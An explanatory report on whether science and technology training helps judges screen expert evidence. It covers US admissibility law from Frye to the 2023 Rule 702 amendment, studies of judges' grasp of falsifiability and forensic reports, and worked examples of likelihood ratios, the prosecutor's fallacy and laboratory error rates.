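# Does Technical Training Change How Judges Screen Scientific and Digital Evidence?

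## What screening evidence involves and how training could change it

Courts rely on expert witnesses for facts that judges and jurors cannot work out for themselves, such as whether a drug causes birth defects or whose DNA is on a gun. Some of this evidence is unsound, and in many legal systems a judge has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Most judges have no scientific training. For several decades universities, court bodies and private organisations have offered them courses in scientific method, statistics, DNA, forensic science and economics, and more recently in digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI). It is hard to establish whether these courses change what judges understand, and then how they rule, partly because "better screening" can mean several things.

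### What a judge decides when a party objects

The US federal case *United States v. Gissantaner* illustrates what screening scientific evidence involves. The defendant, a convicted felon, was accused of possessing a gun found in his roommate's drawer. The handle carried DNA from several people. Prosecutors wanted to present a result from STRmix, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. It had produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1, meaning that the DNA result was 49 million times more probable if the defendant had contributed to the sample than if he had not. The trial judge excluded the result as unreliable, but in 2021 an appeal court applied the same legal test and reversed that ruling. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US judges, sets out the appeal court's reasons. Researchers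 had tested the program on laboratory-made mixtures and written more than 50 peer-reviewed articles about it. It correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1% of the time, and the FBI and many government laboratories used it.

Lawyers use the term gatekeeping for a judge's decision about whether the jury may hear evidence, which is separate from how much the evidence proves. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs this decision for expert testimony. The expert must be qualified, and the testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply them reliably to the case. If nobody objects to an expert, the judge need not make any findings. If a party objects, the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each challenged requirement.

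The judge can decide on the written papers or hold a hearing at which the experts testify, but has to rule even when the science is hard, and has to put the reasons on the record. In *McClain v. Metabolife* the trial judge held a full hearing on two scientific witnesses, did not "pretend to know enough" to exclude them, and let the jury hear both. The appeal court treated that failure to rule as an error in itself.

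### From general acceptance to reliability

Screening scientific evidence used to be simpler for judges. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Most American courts adopted that standard, which a judge could apply largely by finding out how many scientists in the relevant field accepted the technique.

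*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) ended the use of general acceptance as the only test for scientific evidence in the federal courts. Families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had lost their case because their experts' methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that judges had to examine for themselves whether the experts' reasoning was reliable. It suggested questions to ask, now known as the Daubert factors: whether the theory can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is and what standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. Much of the case for judicial training starts from Chief Justice Rehnquist's objection that the ruling would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

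Two later rulings clarified the test. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that appeals courts should overturn a trial judge's decision on whether to admit expert testimony only for abuse of discretion. Much therefore depends on what the individual trial judge understands. In that case, an electrician's experts had attributed his lung cancer to industrial chemicals called PCBs, relying partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer. The Court found an "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion, and said that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's word.

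The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping to experts who are not scientists. A minivan's tyre had burst, killing a passenger, and an engineer proposed to testify that a defect was to blame. He reasoned that a tyre showing fewer than two of four signs of misuse must have been defective. This tyre was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures, and showed some of the signs he listed. The justices upheld the exclusion of his testimony. They also said that the Daubert factors are flexible and that a judge may choose those that suit the field, so a course that taught them as a checklist would misstate the law.

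An amendment in 2000 wrote these rulings into Rule 702, but many courts still left juries to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method carefully. Daniel Capra, the reporter to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes the response in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). The 2023 text states explicitly that the side offering the expert must satisfy the judge on each requirement. It also directs judges to the opinion itself, so they can stop an expert who uses a respectable method but claims more than it supports. Capra had found overstatement by forensic experts in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. In its note to the amendment, the committee warns forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective.

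### Admissibility, authentication and weight

Suppose the prosecution has a recording of a telephone call in which someone arranges a drug sale. Authentication means showing that the recording is what the prosecution says it is, rather than a fabrication or a recording of some other call. US federal courts set a fairly low bar for this, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the recording genuine. Admissibility is the wider question of whether the court may receive the evidence. A genuine recording can still be excluded on other grounds, and expert testimony identifying the voice must separately satisfy Rule 702. Weight is how much the admitted evidence proves, which is decided by the jury, or by the judge when there is no jury.

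The line between admissibility and weight causes the most trouble. If an expert has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has not read every study on the subject, that gap affects the weight of the testimony, and the other side can raise it in cross-examination. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad*, two experts blamed a man's cancer on asbestos carried home on his father's work clothes, without any information on how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work. The appeal court held that their testimony was inadmissible because they did not have a sufficient basis for their opinions.

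The distinction matters less when there is no jury. Several US appeal courts have let judges sitting alone apply Rule 702 more loosely, reasoning that a judge can hear doubtful evidence and discount it, though one court has expressed scepticism about the practice.

Dutch criminal courts routinely weigh evidence rather than relying mainly on exclusion. Law & More's *Evidence in Dutch criminal cases*, a law firm's guide, lists five lawful forms of evidence, including expert statements and written documents, and even unlawfully obtained evidence is not automatically excluded. The evidence must convince the judges of guilt, but the law gives them little guidance on how to reach that decision. Mackor's *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* (2025) says this leaves the judge more "helpless" than free. For example, a Netherlands Forensic Institute report might state that the findings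 are "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made a print than if a similar shoe did, which the institute defines as 100 to 10,000 times more likely. The court must combine that with everything else in the case. A study of training would therefore have to examine how much weight Dutch judges give to strong and weak reports, because counting exclusions would miss most of what training could do for them.

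Champod and Vuille's *Scientific Evidence in Europe*, a study for the Council of Europe, discusses risks to fairness between the parties under both accusatorial and inquisitorial procedure. It also documents cases in which faulty forensic evidence seems to have played a critical part.

### The scientific terms, in one example

Four ideas recur in the Daubert factors and in the courses that teach them. A hypothetical shoe-print laboratory can illustrate all four. Its examiners say they can tell whether a particular shoe left a particular print.

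A claim is falsifiable if some observation could prove it wrong. This one is falsifiable because someone could give the examiners prints from known shoes and check their answers. If the laboratory blamed every mistake on a bad print, no result could count against the claim.

The error rate is how often the method gives the wrong answer, and it includes both false positives and false negatives. If examiners see 1,000 pairs in which the shoe did not make the print and declare a match in 20, the false positive rate is 2%. If they also miss 100 of 1,000 true matches, the false negative rate is 10%. False positives are the greater danger to a defendant, but a single combined error rate doesn't show how common they are.

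Suppose a fingerprint laboratory buys a new imaging system and reports that examiners make fewer mistakes with it. Testing that claim requires a control group of examiners who compare the same prints without the system. If the laboratory gave the system to its most experienced staff, experience would be a confound, meaning that it differs between the groups and could by itself explain the result. The same problem arises in studies of whether a course changes how judges screen evidence.

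### What courses look like

Judges also learn science outside training courses. *The State of Science in the Courtroom* (Petroff, 2025) describes conversations with seven current and retired US federal judges. Four relied on the reference manual, and three had held tutorials at which both sides' experts explained the basic science. The judges repeatedly mentioned a lack of time. They were unusually engaged, and many of them were advisers on the manual's new edition. Two thought that many of their colleagues did not know the manual existed.

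Organised training varies widely in length and aim. The best-known American programme for general science is ASTAR, the Advanced Science and Technology Adjudication Resource. ABA Journal's *Science School for Jurists* described it when it was two years old and had enrolled some 200 judges. Their jurisdictions selected them, and they attended free with support from a Justice Department grant. They began with a three-day "boot camp" on basic science and terminology in subjects such as molecular biology and genetics, then did 120 hours of work, half in class and half at home. They had to promise to stay on the bench for five more years. *Judges as Students of Science in the Law* (Maltese and Domitrovich, 2011), by two state judges with experience of such courses, counts 120 hours over two years for the seminars alone, plus reading and writing. It reports that about 244 judges had graduated and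 roughly 300 more started in 2010. They studied subjects ranging from forensic science and genetics to nanotechnology, and learned how to read a scientific study and run an evidentiary hearing. ASTAR wanted its graduates to take complex cases and advise colleagues.

Technical training for judges ranges from three-day courses to doctorates. The Canadian Judicial Council lists a programme of 14 to 16 March 2018 for 39 participants, which covered the fundamentals of computing, hacking and encryption and aimed at "technological competence". Maltese and Domitrovich describe master's and doctoral degrees for serving judges at the University of Nevada, Reno, which include courses in research methods and a thesis. Such different programmes are unlikely to have the same effect, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

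### Four outcomes a course can have

An organiser can assess whether judges were satisfied with a course, know more after it, rule better on hypothetical cases, or rule better in court. Most funders care about rulings in court, but satisfaction is by far the easiest to measure.

Judges can be satisfied with a course without having learned anything from it. A judge may leave a lively genetics lecture feeling well informed but still unable to say what a likelihood ratio means, and a judge who has misunderstood a point cannot report that on the feedback form. Lee Sinclair, an Ohio judge and ASTAR graduate, told the ABA Journal that a seminar on cancer had helped settle a malpractice case by leading to better questions for the parties. This is only one judge's account of one case, but it describes a real benefit that would not appear in any count of admissibility rulings.

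Judges may not apply what they learn in training. A judge who can define a control group in a quiz may not notice that the study in an expert's report lacks one, since nothing in the report points out the omission. A judge who does notice must still decide whether the flaw is serious enough to exclude the evidence, which is partly a legal judgment.

Researchers test that step with vignette studies, in which judges rule on invented cases and the researchers vary the evidence. Some judges might read about a study with a control group, and others about the same study without one. Because the researchers built the flaw in, they know which answer is right. But a judge reading a vignette has the relevant facts on a page or two and a hint that the science matters. In a courtroom, the flaw may never come up because the lawyers missed it or did not object. The judge there also has a full docket, precedents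 to follow and two paid experts who contradict each other.

Rulings in real cases are the outcome that matters, but they are hard to evaluate. A researcher can count how often trained judges exclude experts, but usually cannot tell which exclusions were correct. *Judges' Daubert Decisions* (2024), in a handbook from Miller, Yelderman and colleagues, notes that all federal and nearly all state courts now use the Daubert standard, and adds that "we know little about how judges fulfill their gatekeeping role".

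### Excluding more is not the same as screening better

Judges can exclude more evidence after training without getting better at telling sound evidence from unsound. Suppose a group of judges admits 80% of each kind before training. After course A, they would admit 60% of each, so they would exclude more evidence but distinguish no better. After course B, they would still admit 80% of the sound evidence but only 50% of the unsound, so they would distinguish better. The last column of the table assumes that judges see equal amounts of sound and unsound evidence.

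| | Sound evidence admitted | Unsound evidence admitted | Discrimination (the gap) | Exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 20% |
| After course A | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 40% |
| After course B | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 35% |

Discrimination here means the ability to tell sound evidence from unsound, measured as the gap between the admission rates for each. Course A doubled the exclusion rate but left discrimination at zero. Its judges became suspicious of experts in general, and for every additional unsound item they excluded, they also excluded a sound one. Only course B improved discrimination, but an evaluator who saw only exclusion rates would rank course A first, because its judges excluded 40% of the evidence and course B's excluded 35%.

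The exclusion rate also depends on what lawyers choose to challenge. Without any change in how they screen evidence, the judges from course B would exclude 44% of the challenged evidence if four-fifths of it were unsound, but 26% if only a fifth were.

Excluding sound expert evidence can end a good civil claim before trial, because defendants often ask the court to exclude the plaintiff's expert and, at the same time, to end the case for lack of proof. Screening too strictly is also a legal error. In *Ruiz-Troche v. Pepsi Cola*, a trial judge barred a pharmacologist's estimate of how much cocaine a dead driver had taken, because other pharmacologists used a different technique. The appeal court held that the judge had "set the bar too high".

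### Finding out whether the course did it

Even with a good measure, trained judges may differ from untrained ones for reasons unrelated to the course. Jurisdictions selected ASTAR's judges, who accepted a heavy workload. One of them, Michael Miller of Arizona, "jumped at the chance", according to the ABA Journal. Judges like that may well have handled scientific evidence more carefully before the course began. This is a selection effect, meaning a difference that already existed and affected who took the course. A researcher who simply compared graduates with everyone else would count that difference as a benefit of training.

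Random assignment deals with this most cleanly. If 100 judges apply and a lottery gives 50 of them places this year and the other 50 places next year, the two groups should differ only by chance, including in enthusiasm. The judges who are waiting serve as the control group, and all 100 eventually get the training.

Often the courses took place years ago and judges were not randomly assigned to them. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in trained judges' rulings with the change over the same period among judges not yet trained. Suppose the trained judges' exclusion rate rose from 20% to 35% while the others' rose from 15% to 25%. The estimated effect of the course is the first group's 15-point increase minus the second group's 10-point increase, or 5 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as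 an amendment to Rule 702 that took effect in the same year. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the course. If the judges who signed up were already growing stricter faster than their colleagues, some or all of those 5 points would have appeared anyway. And because the example measures only exclusion rates, researchers could not use even a sound estimate of 5 points to distinguish a course like A from a course like B.

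## What judges understand before they are trained

Most judges come to scientific evidence with a lawyer's education. *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (Faigman, 2025) cites figures showing that fewer than 5,000 applicants to US law schools in 2023, or 6.6%, had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, while more than 50,000 had studied the arts, humanities or social sciences. These figures describe future judges better than present ones, who applied decades ago, but Faigman, a law school dean, thinks the profession has always attracted people who avoided science. He calls better scientific training for judges a virtuous but "deeply unlikely" solution and would rather have independent scientists review expert reports. A company he co-founded sold that service until it went out of business in 2020.

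A judge's degree is only a rough guide to how well the judge can evaluate an expert's report. Organisers need to measure judges' understanding before a course begins so that they can decide what to teach and later tell whether the course worked. Researchers have asked judges to say how well prepared they feel, explain scientific concepts, rate the reliability of different forensic methods, and assess good and bad evidence. Judges look much better prepared on some of these measures than on others.

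### What 400 state judges could explain

The best-known measurement comes from *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), a survey of 400 US state court judges. It used proportionate stratified random sampling, which means dividing a population into groups and picking people at random from each group in proportion to its size. *Judges and epidemiological evidence* (Richardson, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2003), by four members of the same team, describes the list of judges from which they sampled as very complete. This sample provides a much better baseline than a survey of judges who happen to attend a conference.

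The survey began with a fixed set of questions asked by telephone, and 400 judges took part, 71% of those approached. Of these, 81%, or about 325, completed a second part by telephone or post. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002) point out in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony in Federal Civil Trials* that over half of the 400 sat in states that followed Daubert. The others worked under a different standard and had less professional reason to learn the Daubert factors.

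Most judges nevertheless supported the gatekeeping role that Daubert had given them, whichever standard their own state used. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?*, a summary of later research, reports that 91% thought the role appropriate for judges, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them well enough for it. Moreno's *Eyes Wide Shut* (2003) adds that 94% found Daubert had some or a great deal of value in their decisions.

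Their explanations of the Daubert factors were much weaker. Of the 400 judges, only 5% (about 20) showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% (about 16) of error rate. Refusals are unlikely to explain such low figures. Even if the judges who declined to take part had been three times as likely to understand falsifiability as those who took part, the share among all judges would have been only about 8%.

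The scoring required a clear understanding of falsifiability. A judge who said only that an expert's evidence might be false, without any idea of a test, would not have met this standard. The other 95% therefore include judges with a partial or muddled idea of falsifiability as well as judges with none.

The judges had less trouble with peer review and general acceptance, plausibly because both concern what other people have done: a journal published the study, or most of the field uses the technique. To understand an error rate, a judge has to think about how the method was tested and what counted as a mistake. The judges largely disagreed about which factors mattered most, but as a group they gave general acceptance the most weight. Gatowski and colleagues concluded that judges' working philosophy of science reflected the rhetoric of Daubert more than its substance.

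In the survey, 52% of judges felt prepared but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, so at least about nine in ten of those who felt prepared did not clearly understand it. Planning a course by asking judges what they need may therefore miss gaps in their knowledge. The survey is about 25 years old, which makes it a poor estimate of what judges attending a new course will know, but its results are a good reason to test them.

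### Which forensic methods judges trust

Judges seem to do better at recognising which forensic methods deserve trust. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a survey in which judges rated DNA as the most reliable forensic evidence and bitemarks and shoeprints as the least. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. This is encouraging, but the survey doesn't measure what untrained judges know, because an overwhelming majority of the judges had received training on forensic evidence since joining the bench. Their knowledge may have come from that training.

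Knowing that bitemark comparison is weak also helps a judge only when a party offers bitemark evidence. Judges more often face a report from a respected discipline in which the expert has reasoned badly, and knowing how methods rank will not help them spot the bad reasoning.

### Sound and unsound reports in the Netherlands

A more direct test is to give judges a sound report and an unsound one and see whether they can tell them apart. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation by criminal justice professionals*, de Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2025) ran this test on 133 Dutch professionals: 71 criminal judges, 48 defence lawyers and 14 prosecutors. Each participant read a short description of a case with several possible explanations and two one-page reports, one about bloodstain patterns and one about pathology. One report, chosen at random, was sound, and the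 other was unsound.

Two experts from the Netherlands Forensic Institute helped write the reports, using elements of real cases. Each sound report contained three supported claims and two logically correct conclusions. Each unsound report contained three overconfident, unsupported claims and two instances of the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence given the evidence. All the reports stated the same strength of evidence, so readers could find the flaws only by following the reasoning.

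Participants rated each report's reliability from 1 (very unreliable) to 5 (very reliable). The averages were 3.3 for sound reports and 3.1 for unsound ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.094). Sixty-seven participants rated the sound report reliable or very reliable, and 58 rated the unsound one that way. If those ratings were decisions to rely on the report, discrimination would be about 7 percentage points.

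Fifty-five participants gave both reports the same rating. Of the 78 who did not, 46 rated the sound report higher and 32 rated the unsound report higher. If those 78 had guessed at random, about 39 would have rated the sound report higher.

The paper does not give an effect size, but the test statistic implies a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small by any usual convention. A study with 133 participants could miss an ability that weak, so the result is better read as evidence of weak discrimination than as proof that there was none.

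| Average reliability rating (1 to 5) | Sound report | Unsound report |
|---|---|---|
| All participants (133) | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Judges (71) | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Prosecutors (14) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Defence lawyers (48) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Judges separated the reports a little more than the group as a whole, by 0.3 points, and the lawyers did not separate them at all. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rank the professions.

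Besides rating the reports, participants had to explain in writing why they did or did not find each one incriminating, and the researchers counted how often they criticised its reasoning. Of the 71 judges, 27 (38%) pointed to inadequate reasoning in the unsound report and 14 (20%) did so for the sound one. Across all three professions, participants found fault with 32% of the unsound reports and 15% of the sound ones, a statistically significant difference. The answers about guilt showed a similar pattern. Twenty-five participants said how incriminating the sound report was but answered "I don't know" for the unsound one, and only seven did the reverse.

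Some of these professionals noticed that something was wrong, but too few to move the averages much. Every unsound report contained the prosecutor's fallacy twice, yet only seven of the 133 participants mentioned it, five of them judges.

Participants who had worked longer in criminal law rated both sound and unsound reports as more reliable, so experience did not help them tell the two apart. This is what one would expect if judges come to trust experts over the years without learning which experts were wrong. Participants' ratings were not related to how many forensic reports they read each month or how many courses they had taken in Bayesian statistics.

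The test was probably harder than assessing a report in court, because a Dutch judge would normally have the full case file and a longer report, and could question the expert. But the participants were volunteers who knew that the study was about understanding forensic evidence, which should have made them more careful. Of the 234 people who opened the questionnaire, 94 left during the opening questions about themselves, before they had seen a report. If those who stayed were more interested, Dutch judges in general might do worse.

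### Reputation in place of method

The Dutch reports also carried a logo. Some participants saw the logo of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, some saw the police logo, and others saw the logo of "ForensX", a laboratory the researchers had invented. The three versions were otherwise identical.

The logo made a difference among the 97 participants who could remember it afterwards. On average, they gave the institute's reports 3.4, the police reports 3.2 and the reports from ForensX, the invented laboratory, 2.9. The logo mattered most for unsound reports, which scored 3.3 under the institute's logo and 2.7 under ForensX's. (These two figures come from the paper's table, which fits the overall averages; its text gives a narrower gap.) For sound reports, the differences between the three could be due to chance. Participants also criticised the reasoning in 34% of the ForensX reports, 21% of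 the institute's and 14% of those from the police.

An unfamiliar name seems to have made people read more carefully. The effect on judges in general is probably smaller, however, because the logo had no effect on the 36 participants who misremembered or forgot it, and people who remember a logo may well be those who take most notice of it. The logo also did not change how strong or incriminating participants thought the evidence was.

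Relying on a laboratory's reputation is often reasonable. The institute examines its experts regularly and a national register lists them, so its reports are probably better on average than those of an unknown laboratory. But a judge has to decide about one report, and good institutions sometimes produce bad ones. De Roo and colleagues describe a Dutch case, the Rosmalen flat murder, in which scientists at reputable institutes made claims that were too strong and lacked support. The judges relied on those claims and convicted. Later reports exposed the problem, and an appeal court acquitted the defendant in 2022.

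The reputation of a discipline may have the same effect. Participants rated pathology reports as more reliable than bloodstain reports whether or not the reasoning was sound. They called 12% of the pathology reports and 30% of the bloodstain reports unreliable, and criticised the reasoning in 17% and 31% respectively, although the researchers had built the same kinds of flaw into both. Pathologists are doctors with long training, which may have reassured some readers.

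General acceptance, the factor that the American state judges weighted most heavily, is also a judgment about standing, here a method's standing among scientists. Whether a judge should rely on it depends partly on the law. Asking only what the field thinks satisfies the legal test in a state that uses the Frye standard, but omits most of the required inquiry in a Daubert state. Nir and Liu (2021), in *What Do the Gatekeepers See*, interviewed 41 judges in a state that still uses Frye about how they decide whether scientific evidence is reliable. Interviews are useful because judges can explain how they reached a conclusion, which a rating of 4 out of 5 does not reveal.

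### Applying a concept without being able to define it

Judges could reasonably object that asking them for definitions is an unfair test. People use many concepts they can't define, and a judge who has never seen the word "falsifiability" can still ask an expert whether anyone has checked the method. The law gives this objection some support, since the Daubert factors are flexible and a judge may rule well without using all of them. *Decisional Dimensions in Expert Witness Testimony* argues that falsifiability and peer review indicate scientific validity but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Critics have also attacked the Supreme Court for borrowing falsifiability from the philosopher Karl Popper, and one of them considered his account of science out of date. On this view, a score of 5% might show only that judges are unfamiliar with Popper's work.

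*Up to the courts* (Skene, 2018) opens with an exchange that shows what applying a concept involves. At a Daubert hearing, the federal judge Jed Rakoff asked a firearms examiner for the error rate of his method. The examiner said it was zero. When Rakoff asked how that was possible, the examiner replied that "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". Juries may have convicted because they believed the examiner, so the convictions cannot show that he was right. A judge can see this without a textbook definition, but does have to understand that an error rate requires an independent check on the answers. A judge who knew only that "error rate" was on the list might have asked the question, heard "zero" and moved on.

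Gatowski and colleagues asked judges for explanations, so their study cannot settle whether most judges have that practical understanding. Vignette studies can settle it. In a 2019 study summarised by Palo Alto University, the psychologists Chorn and Kovera gave 111 judges a description of a case and of an expert psychologist's proposed testimony about a litigant's intelligence. In one version, the expert had used a highly reliable test without knowing what result to expect. In another, the test was the same but the expert expected a particular result, which can bias how a test is given and scored. In a third, the expert had no such expectation but the test had low reliability, meaning that it does not give consistent results.

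On average, the differences between the three versions did not affect the judges' rulings or their ratings of scientific quality, and the judges admitted the flawed versions at high rates. The task did not require them to define reliability or bias, only to respond to those differences.

Judges also failed to separate good evidence from bad in an earlier experiment, Kovera and McAuliff's *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations of psychological science* (2000), although they were strict and the judges in the later experiment were lenient. Florida judges read about a study that an expert wanted to use in a hostile workplace case. The study was either valid or had one of three flaws: no control group, a confound or a biased experimenter. Only 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and the study's validity made no difference to that figure. The judges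 very rarely mentioned the flaw when they gave reasons.

Publication in a peer-reviewed journal made no difference to the Florida judges' decisions either. Peer review is one of the easier concepts for judges to explain, so judges evidently do not always use the factors they can explain.

The Dutch results are the best support for the complaint about definitions. Twenty-seven judges found fault with the reasoning in the unsound report, but only five identified the prosecutor's fallacy, so a vocabulary test would have missed most of the judges who sensed a problem. More than half of the judges did not criticise the report's reasoning at all, however, so it would be wrong to assume that those who didn't name the fallacy all understood the science. Course planners would therefore get a better baseline by asking judges to assess flawed evidence than by quizzing them on terms, and the judges'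 written reasons are worth collecting along with their rulings.

All these experiments leave out the lawyers, who should point out the flaws in a real case. Chorn and Kovera also gave the same testimony to 95 attorneys. The attorneys rated the less reliable test lower but did not mark down the psychologist who knew what result to expect. Neither flaw affected whether they would ask the judge to exclude the evidence. In an earlier study, attorneys read the same research summaries as the Florida judges, and 95% said they would seek exclusion if they were opposing the expert. Most described this as a routine tactic against unfavourable experts. A judge who receives such a motion therefore learns very little about whether the science is sound.

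## Teaching judges probability and DNA evidence

Few of the judges in de Roo and colleagues' experiment named the prosecutor's fallacy when a report contained it. A judge who misses it can misread reports on DNA, fingerprints, shoe prints or faces, because forensic scientists increasingly word their conclusions the same way for all of them. Judges, lawyers and even forensic scientists have found the idea behind this wording hard to learn, although explaining it takes only multiplication.

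### What the expert's number means

Suppose the police find a size 41 shoe print at a burglary and arrest a man who wears size 41. The print is what we would expect if he left it, but so many people wear size 41 that the match alone does not make him the likely burglar. This example comes from *Bijkans begrepen?* ("Almost understood?") by de Keijser, Elffers and colleagues (2009), a Dutch study of how well lawyers and judges understand forensic reports. An expert can estimate how probable such a print is if the suspect's shoe made it, but no one can estimate how probable it is that his shoe made the print without considering the other evidence in the case.

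To measure how much the print proves, the expert also needs to know how probable it would be if some other shoe had made it. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. If a tenth of the shoes that could have made the print are size 41, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10. Bayes' rule shows what a court can do with that number:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

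The prior odds are the odds that the suspect is the source, based on everything except the forensic result. The posterior odds also include that result. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* explains that the prior odds are outside the expert's field, so the expert should report only the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 100 and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, meaning that, on the other evidence, someone else is a thousand times more likely than the defendant to be the source. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 1 to 10, which is one chance in eleven, or about 9%, that the defendant is the source. The same forensic result can lead to a very different conclusion in a case with different prior odds.

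| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability that the suspect is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 to 1 | 100 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A judge may hear that a DNA result is a hundred times more probable if the suspect is the source than if someone else is, and conclude that there is a 99% chance the suspect is the source. That judge has assumed even prior odds, probably without noticing: that before the DNA result was considered, the suspect was as likely as not to be the source.

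### Six people who match

DNA evidence makes the mistake more tempting because the numbers are so large. Suppose a crime-scene profile occurs in one person in a million and the defendant has it. If five million other people could equally well have left the DNA, about five of them would match by chance. With no other evidence to distinguish the defendant from those five, the probability that he is the source is about one in six. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because multiplying prior odds of 1 to 5 million by a million gives odds of 1 to 5.

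The one-in-a-million figure is the probability that a person who is not the source would match. The prosecutor's fallacy is to present it as the probability that the DNA came from someone other than the defendant. A prosecutor who does this turns a probability of about 17% that the defendant is the source into one of 99.9999%. The two statements sound almost alike, and experts confuse them too. In *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) quote the transcript of a Texas case that gives a "one in 5 billion chance that anybody else could have committed the crime". That statement also treats being the source of the DNA as the same thing as having committed the crime.

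Defence lawyers commit a different fallacy when they argue that a match shared with five other people proves next to nothing. In the example, the match raised the probability that the defendant was the source from about one in five million to one in six. There is usually other evidence too. If that evidence had already put the odds at 1 to 10, the same match would have raised them to 100,000 to 1.

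The other evidence can also point away from the defendant. Lindsey and colleagues describe *Regina v. Adams*, an English rape case in which only a DNA match and the area where the defendant lived linked him to the crime. The victim said he did not look much like her attacker, and he had an alibi. The jury convicted him. The jurors could not work out from the match probability alone how much weight to give those two points.

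### Errors outside the match probability

A match probability measures only the chance of a coincidental match, not the chance of a laboratory error. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a population of 10 million, in which about 10 people share a one-in-a-million profile. If the laboratory wrongly declares a match three times in every 1,000 tests, testing everyone would produce about 30,000 false matches. Only 10 of the 30,010 people reported as matching would have the profile.

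No laboratory tests a whole population, and the error rate in this example came from proficiency tests in the 1990s, so a judge today should ask for the laboratory's own figures. But the same arithmetic applies to any laboratory that sometimes makes errors. With a false positive rate of 0.3%, the likelihood ratio for a reported match cannot exceed about 333, however rare the profile is. Lawyers may argue over whether the match probability is one in a million or one in a billion, but the difference hardly changes this ratio. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone has repeated the test on a fresh sample.

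In *Current state*, Kennedy and Champod (2026) discuss the case of Farah Jama, an Australian. A court convicted him of rape because his DNA matched the DNA on an intimate swab, with no other incriminating evidence. The DNA was his, but it had reached the swab through contamination in the hospital's examination room, unrelated to the alleged assault. A repeat test would not have prevented his conviction. A likelihood ratio about whose DNA it is does not help a court decide how the DNA got there.

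Experts are often first asked that question while testifying. Kennedy and Champod cite a US survey of 54 participants in which 53% said they would respond with general statements about which scenario was more probable. Such statements often involve the prosecutor's fallacy, so a judge cannot count on the expert to avoid it.

### How well professionals read the reports

De Keijser and colleagues tested this directly in 2008 with 118 Dutch criminal judges, 69 defence lawyers and 99 staff of the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Everyone read two invented reports. In one, an examiner had compared a suspect's face with footage of a street robbery and concluded that the results were "much more likely" if the suspect was the person in the footage. In the other, a chemist had compared tape from a petrol station robbery with a roll from the suspect's home and concluded that the results were "slightly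 more likely" if the tape came from that roll. For each report, participants judged whether seven statements interpreted the conclusion correctly.

The judges and the lawyers each averaged 4.3 correct answers out of seven, and the forensic staff 5.2, where guessing would average 3.5. The most common error was the prosecutor's fallacy. More than 80% of the judges and lawyers agreed that the suspect was more likely than someone else to be the person on the footage, or that his roll was more likely than another to be the source of the tape. Among the forensic staff, 58% made this error with the tape and 63% with the face. One participant, asked to put a conclusion in their own words, wrote "It is him." Yet about 90% of participants also accepted a correct paraphrase of the conclusion, so most of them evidently saw no difference between the correct statement and the fallacy.

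Judges and lawyers were also confident in their own understanding, rating it 5.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Forensic staff rated theirs 6.2. The 5.3 rating can't be compared directly with the 4.3 score because the two scales measure different things, but the self-ratings were only weakly related to the scores.

In court, the judges could have asked colleagues or the expert for help, but those people might have made the same mistake. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the result, since only 41% of the judges and lawyers had come across this kind of conclusion in a real case.

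Later Dutch research suggests the problem persisted. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals* (Van Straalen, De Poot and colleagues, 2020), 269 professionals, including detectives, crime scene investigators, prosecutors, lawyers and judges, assessed 768 fingerprint reports. Some reports gave a likelihood ratio in numbers, some gave one in words, and others gave a categorical conclusion, which states a finding about the source without a ratio. Participants answered about a quarter of the questions wrongly and generally overrated their understanding. They also judged a weak categorical conclusion to be weaker than the other weak conclusions, although the researchers had made them comparable.

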